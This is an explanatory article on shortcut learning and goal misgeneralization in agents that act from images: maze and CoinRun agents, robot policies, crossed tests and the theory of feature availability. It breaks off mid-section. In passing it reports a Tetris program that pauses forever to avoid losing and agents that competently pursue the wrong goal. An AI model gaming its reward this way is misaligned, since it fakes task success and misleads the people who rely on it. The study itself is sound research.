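# Shortcut learning from low-level visual cues in agents that act from pixels, and how experimenters control what the pixels show

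## How an agent learns to act from images

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network solves its training task by a rule its designers did not intend, and the rule fails when conditions change. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's output scores well, but it does not determine which regularity in the data the network uses. If the network controls a video-game character or a robot arm from images, that regularity can be as simple as the amount of red in a few pixels, the digits of an on-screen clock or the camera angle. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks are cases of shortcut learning.

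An agent is a program that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it acts on. In one environment, a mouse stands in a maze where the goal is a yellow diagonal line. The walls and the line's position vary between mazes, but the line's color and shape stay the same. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) built this environment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by altering a maze game from Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels.

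### What the agent receives

Where a person looking at the screen sees a mouse, some walls and a yellow line, the agent receives an array of numbers. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), a later, detailed study of the same maze, describes the input as three colour channels, which are tables of numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. Each pixel has one entry in each channel, so pure red is (255, 0, 0), white is (255, 255, 255) and pure yellow is (255, 255, 0). Because there is no yellow channel, a program has to combine channels to respond specifically to yellow. It can respond to red using only the red channel, where a yellow object and a red one look the same.

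The images are small. The Procgen games, described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), produce images of 64 by 64 pixels in three channels, or 12,288 numbers. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 by 128 pixels for its platform game, or 49,152 numbers. Experiments on old Atari games usually discard colour as well. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows a typical procedure, which turns frames of 210 by 160 pixels grey, shrinks them to 84 by 84 and stacks successive frames together. An agent that receives these frames can still use brightness but not the red channel.

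Shrinking an image can remove the object the agent is supposed to find. The maze program draws each picture at 512 by 512 pixels for human viewers, then reduces it to 64 by 64 for the agent. The largest mazes have 25 by 25 squares, so each square is two or three pixels wide in the agent's image. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined 100 random levels of this size and found that the line had vanished from the agent's image in about half of them. Where it survived, it was a patch of one to four pixels that still showed its colour clearly but little of its shape.

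The simulator (the program that runs the game) keeps a record of which squares are walls, where the mouse is and where the goal is. This record is the latent state, the set of facts that determine what happens next and what earns reward. The simulator draws the picture from the latent state, and could draw the same state in other colours or from another angle. In the platform game of Cherepanov and colleagues, the simulator exposes the latent state only for logging and evaluation, never to the agent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general case, in which the agent gets an observation derived from the state of the world, possibly partial or noisy. For example, an image that contains a door could come from many different places in a building, each calling for a different action. The maze is easier in this respect because all of it is on the screen. It is difficult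 because the image contains more information than the agent needs, with several properties marking the same square as the goal.

### Policy, reward and two ways of training

An agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Textbooks write it as π(a | o), the probability of action *a* given observation *o*. In the maze, the useful actions are moves in the four compass directions. A lookup table could not hold such a policy, because the number of possible 64-by-64 colour images has more than 29,000 digits. A neural network is used instead, and its weights determine how it responds to images it has never received.

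An episode is one attempt at the task. In the maze it ends when the mouse reaches the goal or after 500 steps, whichever comes first. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, here +10 on reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The usual measure of an episode is its return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a policy that takes the shorter route has a slightly higher return.

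Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on this signal. The agent plays many episodes, at first acting more or less at random, and after each batch an algorithm changes the weights so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. The maze and Procgen experiments mostly use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The agent's only information about the goal, including what it looks like, is that some episodes ended with +10.

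Imitation learning trains an agent on a teacher's demonstrations and, as *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) points out, does not depend on any reward. A computer records what the teacher observes and does while performing the task, and training adjusts the network until it produces the same actions for the same observations. The goal is still ambiguous, however. If a teacher steers the mouse to the yellow line a thousand times, the recordings look the same whether the teacher was following the shape or the colour.

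Researchers commonly train robots by imitation, often giving the agent text as well as images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs the commands that move the robot. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already been trained on many images and texts, and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks.

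Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, trace this design to the model RT-2 and say it has been the standard since. RT-2's predecessor, RT-1, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes of 700 tasks. Their definition excludes systems that only select from ready-made skills. According to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), recent evaluations show that general-purpose frontier models can also issue robot actions directly, though their reliability varies from task to task.

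A policy that is given an instruction can also learn to ignore it. Suppose the maze held both a line and a gem, and the instruction named one of them. If every recording of "go to the line" came from a camera tilted to the left, and every recording of "go to the gem" from a camera tilted to the right, a policy could imitate the teacher perfectly by using the tilt and never the words. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) distinguishes between the task that a robot's instruction specifies, the visual information needed to carry it out, and a visual cue that is irrelevant to the right action.

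### Networks, seeds and test conditions

Most of the game-playing agents use a convolutional network, which slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid of numbers showing where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply more filters to that grid, and the last layers turn the result into a score for each action.

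Some filters for the maze are easy to write by hand. A filter one pixel wide, with weights 1, 0 and 0 for the red, green and blue channels, copies the red value. With weights 1, 1 and −1, it gives 510 on pure yellow and at most 255 on any other colour whose channels are each fully on or fully off. Detecting the line takes a larger filter, such as one three pixels by three, with a weight of 2 on the diagonal and −1 on the other six cells in all three channels. It gives zero on any uniform patch and a high value on a diagonal line of any colour but black, at least against a dark background. One network can contain all of these filters. Geirhos and colleagues note that convolutions make it harder for a network to base its answer on where an object is, because the same filter applies everywhere. A maze agent still needs some information about location to work out which way to go.

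Training starts from random weights, which depend on a random seed, the number that initializes the computer's random-number generator. In the maze experiments, the seed also affects which levels the agent sees in training. Running the same code with different seeds therefore produces different networks, which may score equally well but respond differently to unfamiliar images. This is called underspecification, because the training procedure does not determine a single solution. A single trained agent is therefore weak evidence about a method. Cobbe and colleagues averaged over three or four seeds, and Cherepanov and colleagues used ten for each comparison. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents for a typical experiment, enough to report how many behave in a given way.

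The mildest test of a trained agent uses new levels from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels of each game and testing on the full range of levels, which reveals which agents have memorised particular mazes. They found a great deal of memorising, and some games required as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Machine-learning researchers call new data of the same kind i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Data that differ systematically from the training data are out-of-distribution, or o.o.d. A maze with a red goal would be out-of-distribution for an agent trained only on mazes with yellow goals.

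### Rules that earn the same reward

The designer of the maze may have wanted the mouse to learn the rule "go to lines", but many other rules lead it to the same square, and several of them are simpler than the intended one.

| Rule | What the policy has to read from the image | What else the rule would accept as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the line shape | An arrangement of neighbouring pixels | A line of any colour |
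| Go to anything yellow | Red and green high, blue low | A yellow gem |
| Go to any pixel with a high red value | The red channel alone | A red line, a yellow gem, anything white |
| Go to any pixel with a high green value | The green channel alone | A green line, a yellow gem, anything white |
| Go to the yellow line, and only that | Colour and shape together | Nothing else |

A rule could even use the blue channel, because a yellow line leaves a dark gap there wherever the background contains some blue. Langosco and colleagues use the term "observation ambiguity" for situations in which several features of the image identify the goal.

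Each rule in the table earns the full +10 in every training maze, provided that the line is visible and nothing else in the maze is as red, as green or as yellow. The reward therefore does not show which rule the agent has learned. If two policies choose the same move for every image that can occur in training and both start in the same maze, they receive the same first image and make the same first move, so they receive the same second image, and so on to the end of the episode. Their rewards are the same at every step. The training algorithm works only from images, moves and rewards, and none of these distinguish the two policies. Raising the reward from 10 to 100 or adding a penalty for each step would not help, because both changes affect the two policies equally. This can happen even when the reward function contains no mistake, and Langosco and colleagues stress that a correct reward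 in training does not guarantee that the agent ends up with the intended goal.

This argument slightly simplifies real training. The background textures in the original maze vary, and some contain a lot of red, so a policy that relied on the red channel might occasionally head for a patch of floor and lose some reward. Such differences can favour one rule over another even if nobody planned it.

Fresh mazes from the same generator cannot show which rule the agent learned either, because every one contains a yellow line. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in image classification generally, test data that resemble the training data cannot distinguish between rules that fit both. An experimenter has to build mazes in which the rules lead to different objects. A red line and a yellow gem in the same maze would be a natural choice, since the shape rule leads to the line and the yellow rule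 to the gem. But the green rule also leads to the gem, so an agent that goes there may not have learned anything about yellow. The red rule favours neither object, because both have a full red value.

For any agent that learns from images, whether it plays a game or moves a robot arm, the questions are which of the equally rewarded rules the network learns and how an experimenter can find out.

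## What counts as a shortcut, and what counts as a low-level cue

### Sorting rules by the tests they pass

Where reward cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule, a suitable test can. Geirhos and colleagues classify rules by the tests they pass. In their example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, every star is at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right, so the network could answer by shape or by position. Their four categories work out as follows:

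| Kind of rule | Example | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures with the shapes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Answer "star" if there is any white pixel | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting | Look the picture up in a memorised list | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Answer by position | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Intended | Answer by shape | Passes | Passes | Passes |

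Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on this task. The network connects its units to every pixel instead of sliding filters across the image. It learned to answer based on the shapes' positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

The last column depends on which unusual pictures the experimenter chooses. The moons are smaller than the stars, so a network could also tell them apart by counting white pixels. That rule would still work after the shapes had moved and would fail only if their sizes varied. So a rule that passes one out-of-distribution test may still be a shortcut that another test would expose.

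Held-out data, which researchers set aside before training, are no better at exposing a shortcut than fresh mazes from the same generator, because the cue still works in them. Even a slightly unreliable cue is hard to catch this way. Suppose position gives the wrong answer for one picture in a thousand. A network that uses position will score about 99.9% on held-out pictures, while one that uses shape perfectly will score 100%. On 1,000 pictures, that is a difference of about one answer, which is hard to tell from ordinary error. A larger set estimates the 99.9% more precisely, but only someone who examined the few errors would have reason to suspect position.

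The same thing happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could make reasonable predictions from the pneumonia rate there. Held-out scans from the original hospitals would contain the same tokens, so testing on them would not reveal the shortcut.

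Geirhos and colleagues want an out-of-distribution test to have a clear shift from the training data and a well-defined intended solution. White noise meets the first condition for a network trained on photographs but fails the second, because it has no right answer. They also want the test to be difficult for current models. This last condition is mainly a way to use limited time well, since a test that every model passes is still evidence that none of them depends on the cue in question.

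### Task, relevant content and cue

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Jasper Gerigk and colleagues express this idea formally for robot policies that receive written instructions. They write *T* for the task, *U* for the visual information needed to carry it out, *Z* for the irrelevant cue and *A* for the desired action. The whole image is X = (U, Z). A shortcut becomes possible when task and cue are statistically dependent in the training data:

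I_train(T; Z) > 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if knowing the cue does not help in guessing the task. If two tasks are equally common and each always has its own background, the background identifies the task, and the mutual information is one bit.

The intended policy and the shortcut policy differ in one input:

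π_intended(A | U, T)

π_shortcut(A | U, Z)

Both use *U*, so a robot with a shortcut policy can still find an object and grasp it properly, but it chooses the wrong task.

The dependence between *T* and *Z* only makes a shortcut possible. To find out whether a policy uses it, an experimenter trains on the pairs (T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B) and tests on the crossed pairs (T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A). In the imaginary maze where the camera tilted left for the line and right for the gem, one crossed test gives the instruction "go to the line" with the camera tilted right. A policy that uses the words goes to the line, and one that uses the tilt goes to the gem.

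Gerigk and colleagues define the shortcut rate as the percentage of all crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction, so no episode can be both a success and a shortcut. To decide which task the policy attempted in one simulated test, where a robot arm has to pick up a bowl, they count an episode as a shortcut if the gripper is closer to the wrong bowl when it first closes.

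Suppose an experimenter runs 100 crossed episodes of the maze, 50 for each pair. The mouse reaches the named object in 30 episodes, goes to the object that matches the camera tilt in 55, and gets stuck or wanders in the other 15. Its success rate is 30% and its shortcut rate is 55%. The shortcut rate is a share of all 100 episodes, not of the 70 failures, of which the cue accounts for 79%. Another policy might also succeed 30 times but follow the cue only 5 times and get stuck 65 times. Its success rate would be the same, but it would fail mainly because it cannot handle the unfamiliar combination. Real policies differ at least this much. In the bowl test with the largest camera difference, the policy π0 followed the cue in 99% of crossed episodes, while SmolVLA never did and still succeeded in only 10%.

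A policy can have a high shortcut rate without using the cue. A mouse that always goes to the line, whatever the instruction or camera angle, succeeds in all 50 episodes that call for the line. In the other 50, the instruction names the gem while the camera tilt matches the line, so every one of them counts as a shortcut. The shortcut rate is then 50%, even though the policy uses neither the words nor the tilt. Its success rate on the original training pairs would also be only 50%, which is a good reason to report that figure alongside the shortcut rate, as Gerigk and colleagues do.

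In a maze, the agent may also run over one object by accident on its way to another, which can distort the count. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this by adding an invisible object to mazes with a yellow line, and found that the agent stepped on it about 20% of the time. They therefore treat reaching an object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it.

### Stricter and looser definitions

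Other definitions draw the boundary elsewhere. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, divide everything that generates an observation into task-relevant factors *u*, which include the instruction, and irrelevant factors *v*. A policy has learned a shortcut if its output depends on *v*. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) expresses the corresponding ideal as

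P(a | u, v) = P(a | u),

which means that once the relevant factors are fixed, changing the irrelevant ones makes no difference to the action.

Taken literally, the independence condition is much stricter than a shortcut rate of zero. SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint cue to the wrong bowl, but it succeeded in 62% of episodes with the training pairs and only 10% with the crossed ones. The camera viewpoint clearly affected its actions, so it fails the condition. A policy can still use information about the viewpoint and meet the condition. A robot has to allow for the camera's angle to work out where a bowl is, and if it does so correctly, its movements depend only on the bowl's position.

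For networks that classify images, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut by comparing two features. They note that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. One of their examples is a set of coloured digits, where the network has to separate digits below five from the rest. Their method looks at pairs of pictures on which colour and digit class conflict. For each kind of pair, they calculate

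S = (share of pairs that get the same answer) − (share that should get the same answer).

Suppose the network answers purely by colour. Given two pictures of the same class in different colours, it gives different answers when it should give the same one, so S = 0 − 1 = −1. Given two pictures of different classes in the same colour, it gives the same answer when it should give different ones, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. The shortcut bias is half the difference between these values, (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, which is the maximum. A network that answers purely by digit class has S = 0 in both cases, so its bias is zero.

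This definition uses the same idea as a crossed test, since only conflicting cases count, but it is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if the task has a fully correct feature, every network whose accuracy is above zero and below 100% has some shortcut feature. By this definition, even a network that errs for no systematic reason has a shortcut. The three-way count of successes, cue-following failures and other failures seems more useful for agents, because it allows for mistakes unrelated to the cue.

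### Memorising, breaking down and gaming the reward

Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator reveals memorising, but not a shortcut. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on a single level of a game called Zelda scored close to the maximum on that level, but often scored lower than a random policy on others. Even a large set of training levels may not prevent memorising. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that learned CoinRun, a platform game about reaching a coin, from sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Overfitting was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the agents that performed best were trained on a new level in every episode.

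Training on unlimited levels does not remove a shortcut if every level contains the cue. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents could handle new levels, but when the coin was somewhere else, they generally ignored it and ran to the end.

An agent can also simply fail when its input looks unfamiliar. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. When they turned its image upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This is fragility, because the agent's behaviour did not match any alternative task or cue.

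The same agent failed differently when Shah and colleagues changed its companion. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following. It still steered competently around obstacles while its reward became increasingly negative, which it could have noticed because its observations include its past reward. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: the agent remains capable of the intended task in the new conditions, but its behaviour fits some other goal. They do not assume that the network represents a goal or desires to reach it.

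Goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning overlap, and following the bot is an example of both. But an image classifier can use a shortcut without pursuing anything like a goal. Goal misgeneralization can also occur without a misleading visual cue. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although nothing in the picture misled them about whether monsters were there.

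Langosco and colleagues proposed a mathematical way to distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that has broken down. They calculate how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward, and compare this with how probable the path would be under a policy that pursues nothing in particular. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers mostly judge competence by watching what the agent does.

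An agent may also exploit a flaw in the reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that learned to pause Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. They count this as shortcut learning, but it differs from the other cases in how the agent scores. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a badly chosen reward still scores highly on it, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes scores poorly on the training reward once conditions change. The remedies also differ, because a better reward function might stop the Tetris program from pausing, but the maze agent's reward was already correct.

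### How low is low-level?

A cue is low-level if a network can read it from pixel values or local patterns without recognising objects or how they relate. The extreme case is a single pixel. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) altered one pixel in each training image so that it revealed the image's category.

An object's colour is a low-level cue if nothing else in the scene shares it. In a maze where only the goal is strongly red, an agent can locate the goal from a high value in the red channel. But if a robot has to respond to the colour of a cup on a table full of green and purple objects, it must first find the cup.

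Texture is a clearer case, and *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) treats it as a low-level cue. A texture repeats a small pattern, so a filter a few pixels wide can respond to it all over the image. A network can therefore use the texture of a background without separating the background from the object. A low-level cue can also remain usable in a poor image. In the texture experiments, networks often learned the shortcut from degraded images too, as long as the texture still predicted the label.

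Camera viewpoint is harder to classify. No single pixel gives the camera's angle, and estimating an arbitrary angle takes a fair amount of geometry. But if the training data contain only two fixed viewpoints, a table's edge may cross a certain pixel in one and not the other, and that pixel is then enough to tell them apart. So the same latent factor can be a low-level cue in one dataset and not in another.

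Another player's position is usually not a low-level cue. To follow the bot in Shah and colleagues' world, for example, the agent has to pick it out from the surroundings and track its movement. In Pong, though, the opponent's paddle is a plain bar that moves up and down near one edge of the screen, so a network could read its height from a single column of pixels.

Gerigk and colleagues use a different pair of terms, local and global, for how much of the image a cue affects. In their experiments with a physical robot, the colour of the cup is a local cue and a change of background is a global one, though both may be low-level.

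A cue can be low-level whether or not the designer wanted the policy to use it. In a simulated test by Gerigk and colleagues, a robot places a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right. During training, the background is brown for one task and white for the other. A network can read all of these colours from pixel values, but the mats mark where the cube should go, while the background is irrelevant. An unintended cue can also require recognising and tracking another agent, as with the misleading bot. Removing low-level information from images would therefore not prevent every shortcut, because the bot's path would still be visible, and it could remove colours that the robot needs.

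### Whose intention counts?

If the designer of the maze wanted the agent to find yellow things, and used a line only because it was easy to draw, then an agent that passes the red line and goes to the yellow gem has learned the right rule. Both Langosco and colleagues and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say that the agent has misgeneralized if its designer meant it to seek lines. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

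Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, develop this into a broader objection. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that used the term in a causal sense. Researchers objected to a correlation because it would not hold in new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm if used (80) or was not one a person would use (53). Some papers combined several of these reasons. Researchers who appeal to new data rarely specify which data they mean, but they need to, because for any correlation one can construct a dataset in which it no longer holds.

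The causal definition would not settle the case of the maze. The simulator gives the reward when the mouse reaches the goal object, whatever colour and shape it draws the object in, so neither colour nor shape causes the reward. A correlation can also be dependable without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. A model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well.

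The objection seems right about the word "shortcut", but it does not affect the result of a crossed test. If an agent goes to the yellow gem in 80 mazes out of 100 and to the red line in the other 20, a designer who wanted yellow will count 80 successes and one who wanted lines will count 20. They can still agree on what the agent did and what it will probably do in the next such maze. Intentions are also less of a problem when the task is part of the input. If a robot is told to put a cup on the right and puts it on the left because of the background, it is hard to argue that this was the intended task.

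A more practical limitation is that the results of a crossed test can fit several rules, as they did with the red line and yellow gem. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, it could have been following the rule "go right" or the rule "go to the wall at the end of the level". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which is evidence that the wall was not its destination, whatever the designer intended.

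## Why networks prefer some visual features to others

A policy with only two weights can show how training favours one of two equally reliable cues. Suppose a cart has to move a distance *s*, which changes from episode to episode and is negative when the cart should go left. The policy receives two numbers: the correct distance *s* and the reading of an on-screen gauge, which always equals 3*s* in training. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

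action = w₁ · s + w₂ · 3s = (w₁ + 3w₂)s

Every pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 produces the right action. The pair (1, 0) ignores the gauge, (0, 1/3) uses only the gauge, and infinitely many others combine the two inputs.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A small change in w₂ affects the action three times as much as the same change in w₁, so w₂ grows three times as fast. If both weights start at zero, they keep the ratio of 1 to 3 until they reach (0.1, 0.3), where the error is zero and training stops. The gauge then contributes 0.3 × 3s = 0.9s to the action. If an experimenter reverses the gauge so that it reads −3s, the action becomes 0.1s − 0.9s = −0.8s, and the cart moves the wrong way.

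The gauge is no more accurate than the other input, but its numbers are larger. Of all the pairs of weights that fit, (0.1, 0.3) has the smallest sum of squares, at 0.1, compared with 0.111 for the gauge alone and 1 for the intended rule. Gradient descent tends to end at the smallest weights that fit, or at those closest to where it started. Wu and colleagues use this tendency to explain why networks learn easy shortcuts before the real content of an image. Weights that start at the intended rule, (1, 0), stay there because there is no error to correct.

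### How reliable a cue is and how easy it is to use

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the correct answer in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The cart's two inputs are equally predictive, but the gauge is more available. Here, a network "prefers" a feature if its answers mostly follow that feature when features conflict.

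To set the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues generate artificial data. Each example has a label *y*, either −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers: a core feature z_c and a potential shortcut z_s. Both follow a normal distribution with variance 1, with means yμ_c and yμ_s, so they tend to be positive when the label is positive. The sign of each number is then a guess at the label, and the feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that this guess is right. The mean that gives a chosen predictivity is

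μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1),

where erf is the error function, which measures areas under the bell curve. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of about 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve centred on 1.28 lies above zero. A predictivity of 0.85 requires a mean of about 1.04, and a useless feature, with a predictivity of 0.5, has a mean of zero.

The network never receives the two hidden numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

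x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

in which w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's amplification, and a larger α makes the feature vary over a wider range, like the gauge's factor of three. It can also represent repetition, as when one colour fills many pixels. The second way to set availability is nesting, which passes a feature's part of the input through one or more layers of a random network before adding it. The information is still there, but a network has to undo those layers to recover it.

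Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, because it does carry information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with a statistically optimal classifier. With predictivities of 0.9 for the core feature and 0.85 for the shortcut, and the correlation of 0.6 that they use, the optimal rule gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight. They test the network and the optimal classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and calculate

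reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| ),

where n is 900 and ŷ is the classifier's answer, here coded as 0 or 1. A classifier that uses only the shortcut answers 1 on the 450 points where z_s is positive. The first sum is then 450, and the second is zero because z_c is positive on half of those points and negative on the other half. The reliance is 2/900 × 450 = 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature scores −1. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

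The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 units and learned from 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network preferred the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network preferred it even though the core feature was more predictive. Hermann and colleagues plot one such case, in which the shortcut bias was 0.53.

The bias also depended on the network's design. With the data fixed at an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias. Hermann and colleagues also compared linear networks, which only multiply and add, with networks that apply a nonlinear function after each hidden layer. The most common such function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Linear networks had relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer with ReLU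 was enough to produce a bias. As expected, networks also preferred the less deeply nested feature.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square at random places in images of 224 by 224 pixels. The circle's colour represented the shortcut feature, and the square's colour represented the core feature. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and varied the circle's area from 400 to 2,000 pixels. The larger the circle, the more the network relied on its colour. At 1,600 pixels, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

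They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird was 99% predictive of the label, and they varied how often the background matched. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird made the networks rely more on it, as did removing patches of the background, removing its colour, blurring it or adding noise. This suggests that, for a robot, a global cue such as the background may be more available than a local one such as the colour of a cup.

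### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also explain mathematically why linear and nonlinear networks differ. They use the neural tangent kernel, a function k(x, z) that measures how much a training step on example *z* changes the network's output for example *x*. In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so one can use the initial kernel to predict what the network will learn.

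For a two-layer linear network, the kernel is simply the dot product of the two inputs. For a ReLU network, it also depends on the angle between them:

k(x, z) = |x| |z| h(u), with h(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π,

where *u* is the cosine of the angle. This is hard to work with, so Hermann and colleagues replace h(u) with the approximation 0.265(1 + u)².

The next step is to find the kernel's eigenfunctions. Applying the kernel to a function means averaging that function over the data, with the kernel as the weight. An eigenfunction is a function that this averaging only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The network learns a sum of eigenfunctions. To calculate them, Hermann and colleagues assume that the two classes form very tight clusters around the points (a₁μ₁, a₂μ₂) and (−a₁μ₁, −a₂μ₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications of the two features. The linear kernel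 then has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, and the approximate ReLU kernel has two.

They then rescale one feature's amplification and calculate how far the shape of the learned function changes. With a single eigenfunction, the function can grow or shrink but its shape stays the same, so a linear network is no more sensitive to one feature than to the other. With two eigenfunctions, the mixture can change. For the ReLU network, the two features have equal effects up to the eighth derivative, and the difference at the ninth has the same sign as

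a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and mean. If the features are equally predictive, the more available one always has the larger product. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.7, their means are about 1.28 and 0.52, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification exceeds about 2.4 times the core feature's.

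The theorem does not fully support Hermann and colleagues' conclusion that shortcut bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and a difference that first appears in the ninth derivative may be very small. The assumption of tight clusters is also a problem, because when clusters shrink around fixed means, both features become almost perfectly predictive and little of the trade-off that the theory is about remains. The experiments are better evidence because they use ordinary networks and noisy features.

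### Why the linear cart still follows the gauge

The cart's policy is linear, yet it takes 90% of its action from the gauge. The finding that linear networks have little bias does not apply here because the cart's two inputs never disagree in training. Different weightings of the inputs therefore fit the data equally well, and gradient descent determines which one the policy learns. In the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, each feature is sometimes wrong when the other is right, so one set of weights is better than all others. Amplifying a feature does not change the best rule: if the feature becomes three times as large, its best weight becomes a third as large and its contribution stays the same.

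Suppose the gauge is reversed in one training episode out of 100. The weights must then satisfy both w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ = 1, and the only solution is (1, 0). Gradient descent first moves quickly to about (0.1, 0.3), then corrects the remaining error about 280 times more slowly as it approaches (1, 0). A linear policy can therefore depend on the gauge for a long time, even when the only exact solution gives it zero weight. A large nonlinear network can also treat the reversed episodes as exceptions and use the gauge for the rest.

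The theorem about linear networks is consistent with the cart too. When the clusters are tight, the linear network's prediction is proportional to

a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂.

With amplifications of 1 and 3 and equal means, the second feature contributes nine times as much as the first, as it does for the cart. Such a network is unbiased in the theorem's sense, which concerns changes in the shape of the learned function rather than each feature's share of the output.

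### Cues that predict equally well

When several features are equally predictive, networks rely on some more than others. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* with 64-by-64-pixel pictures of coloured shapes. In the training pictures, colour, size, shape and orientation always changed together, with three categories of each, so any one of them was enough to give the right answer. The test pictures mixed the categories. The network's answer to a picture with the colour of category 3, the shape of category 2 and the size of category 1 shows which cue it uses, as a crossed test does for a robot.

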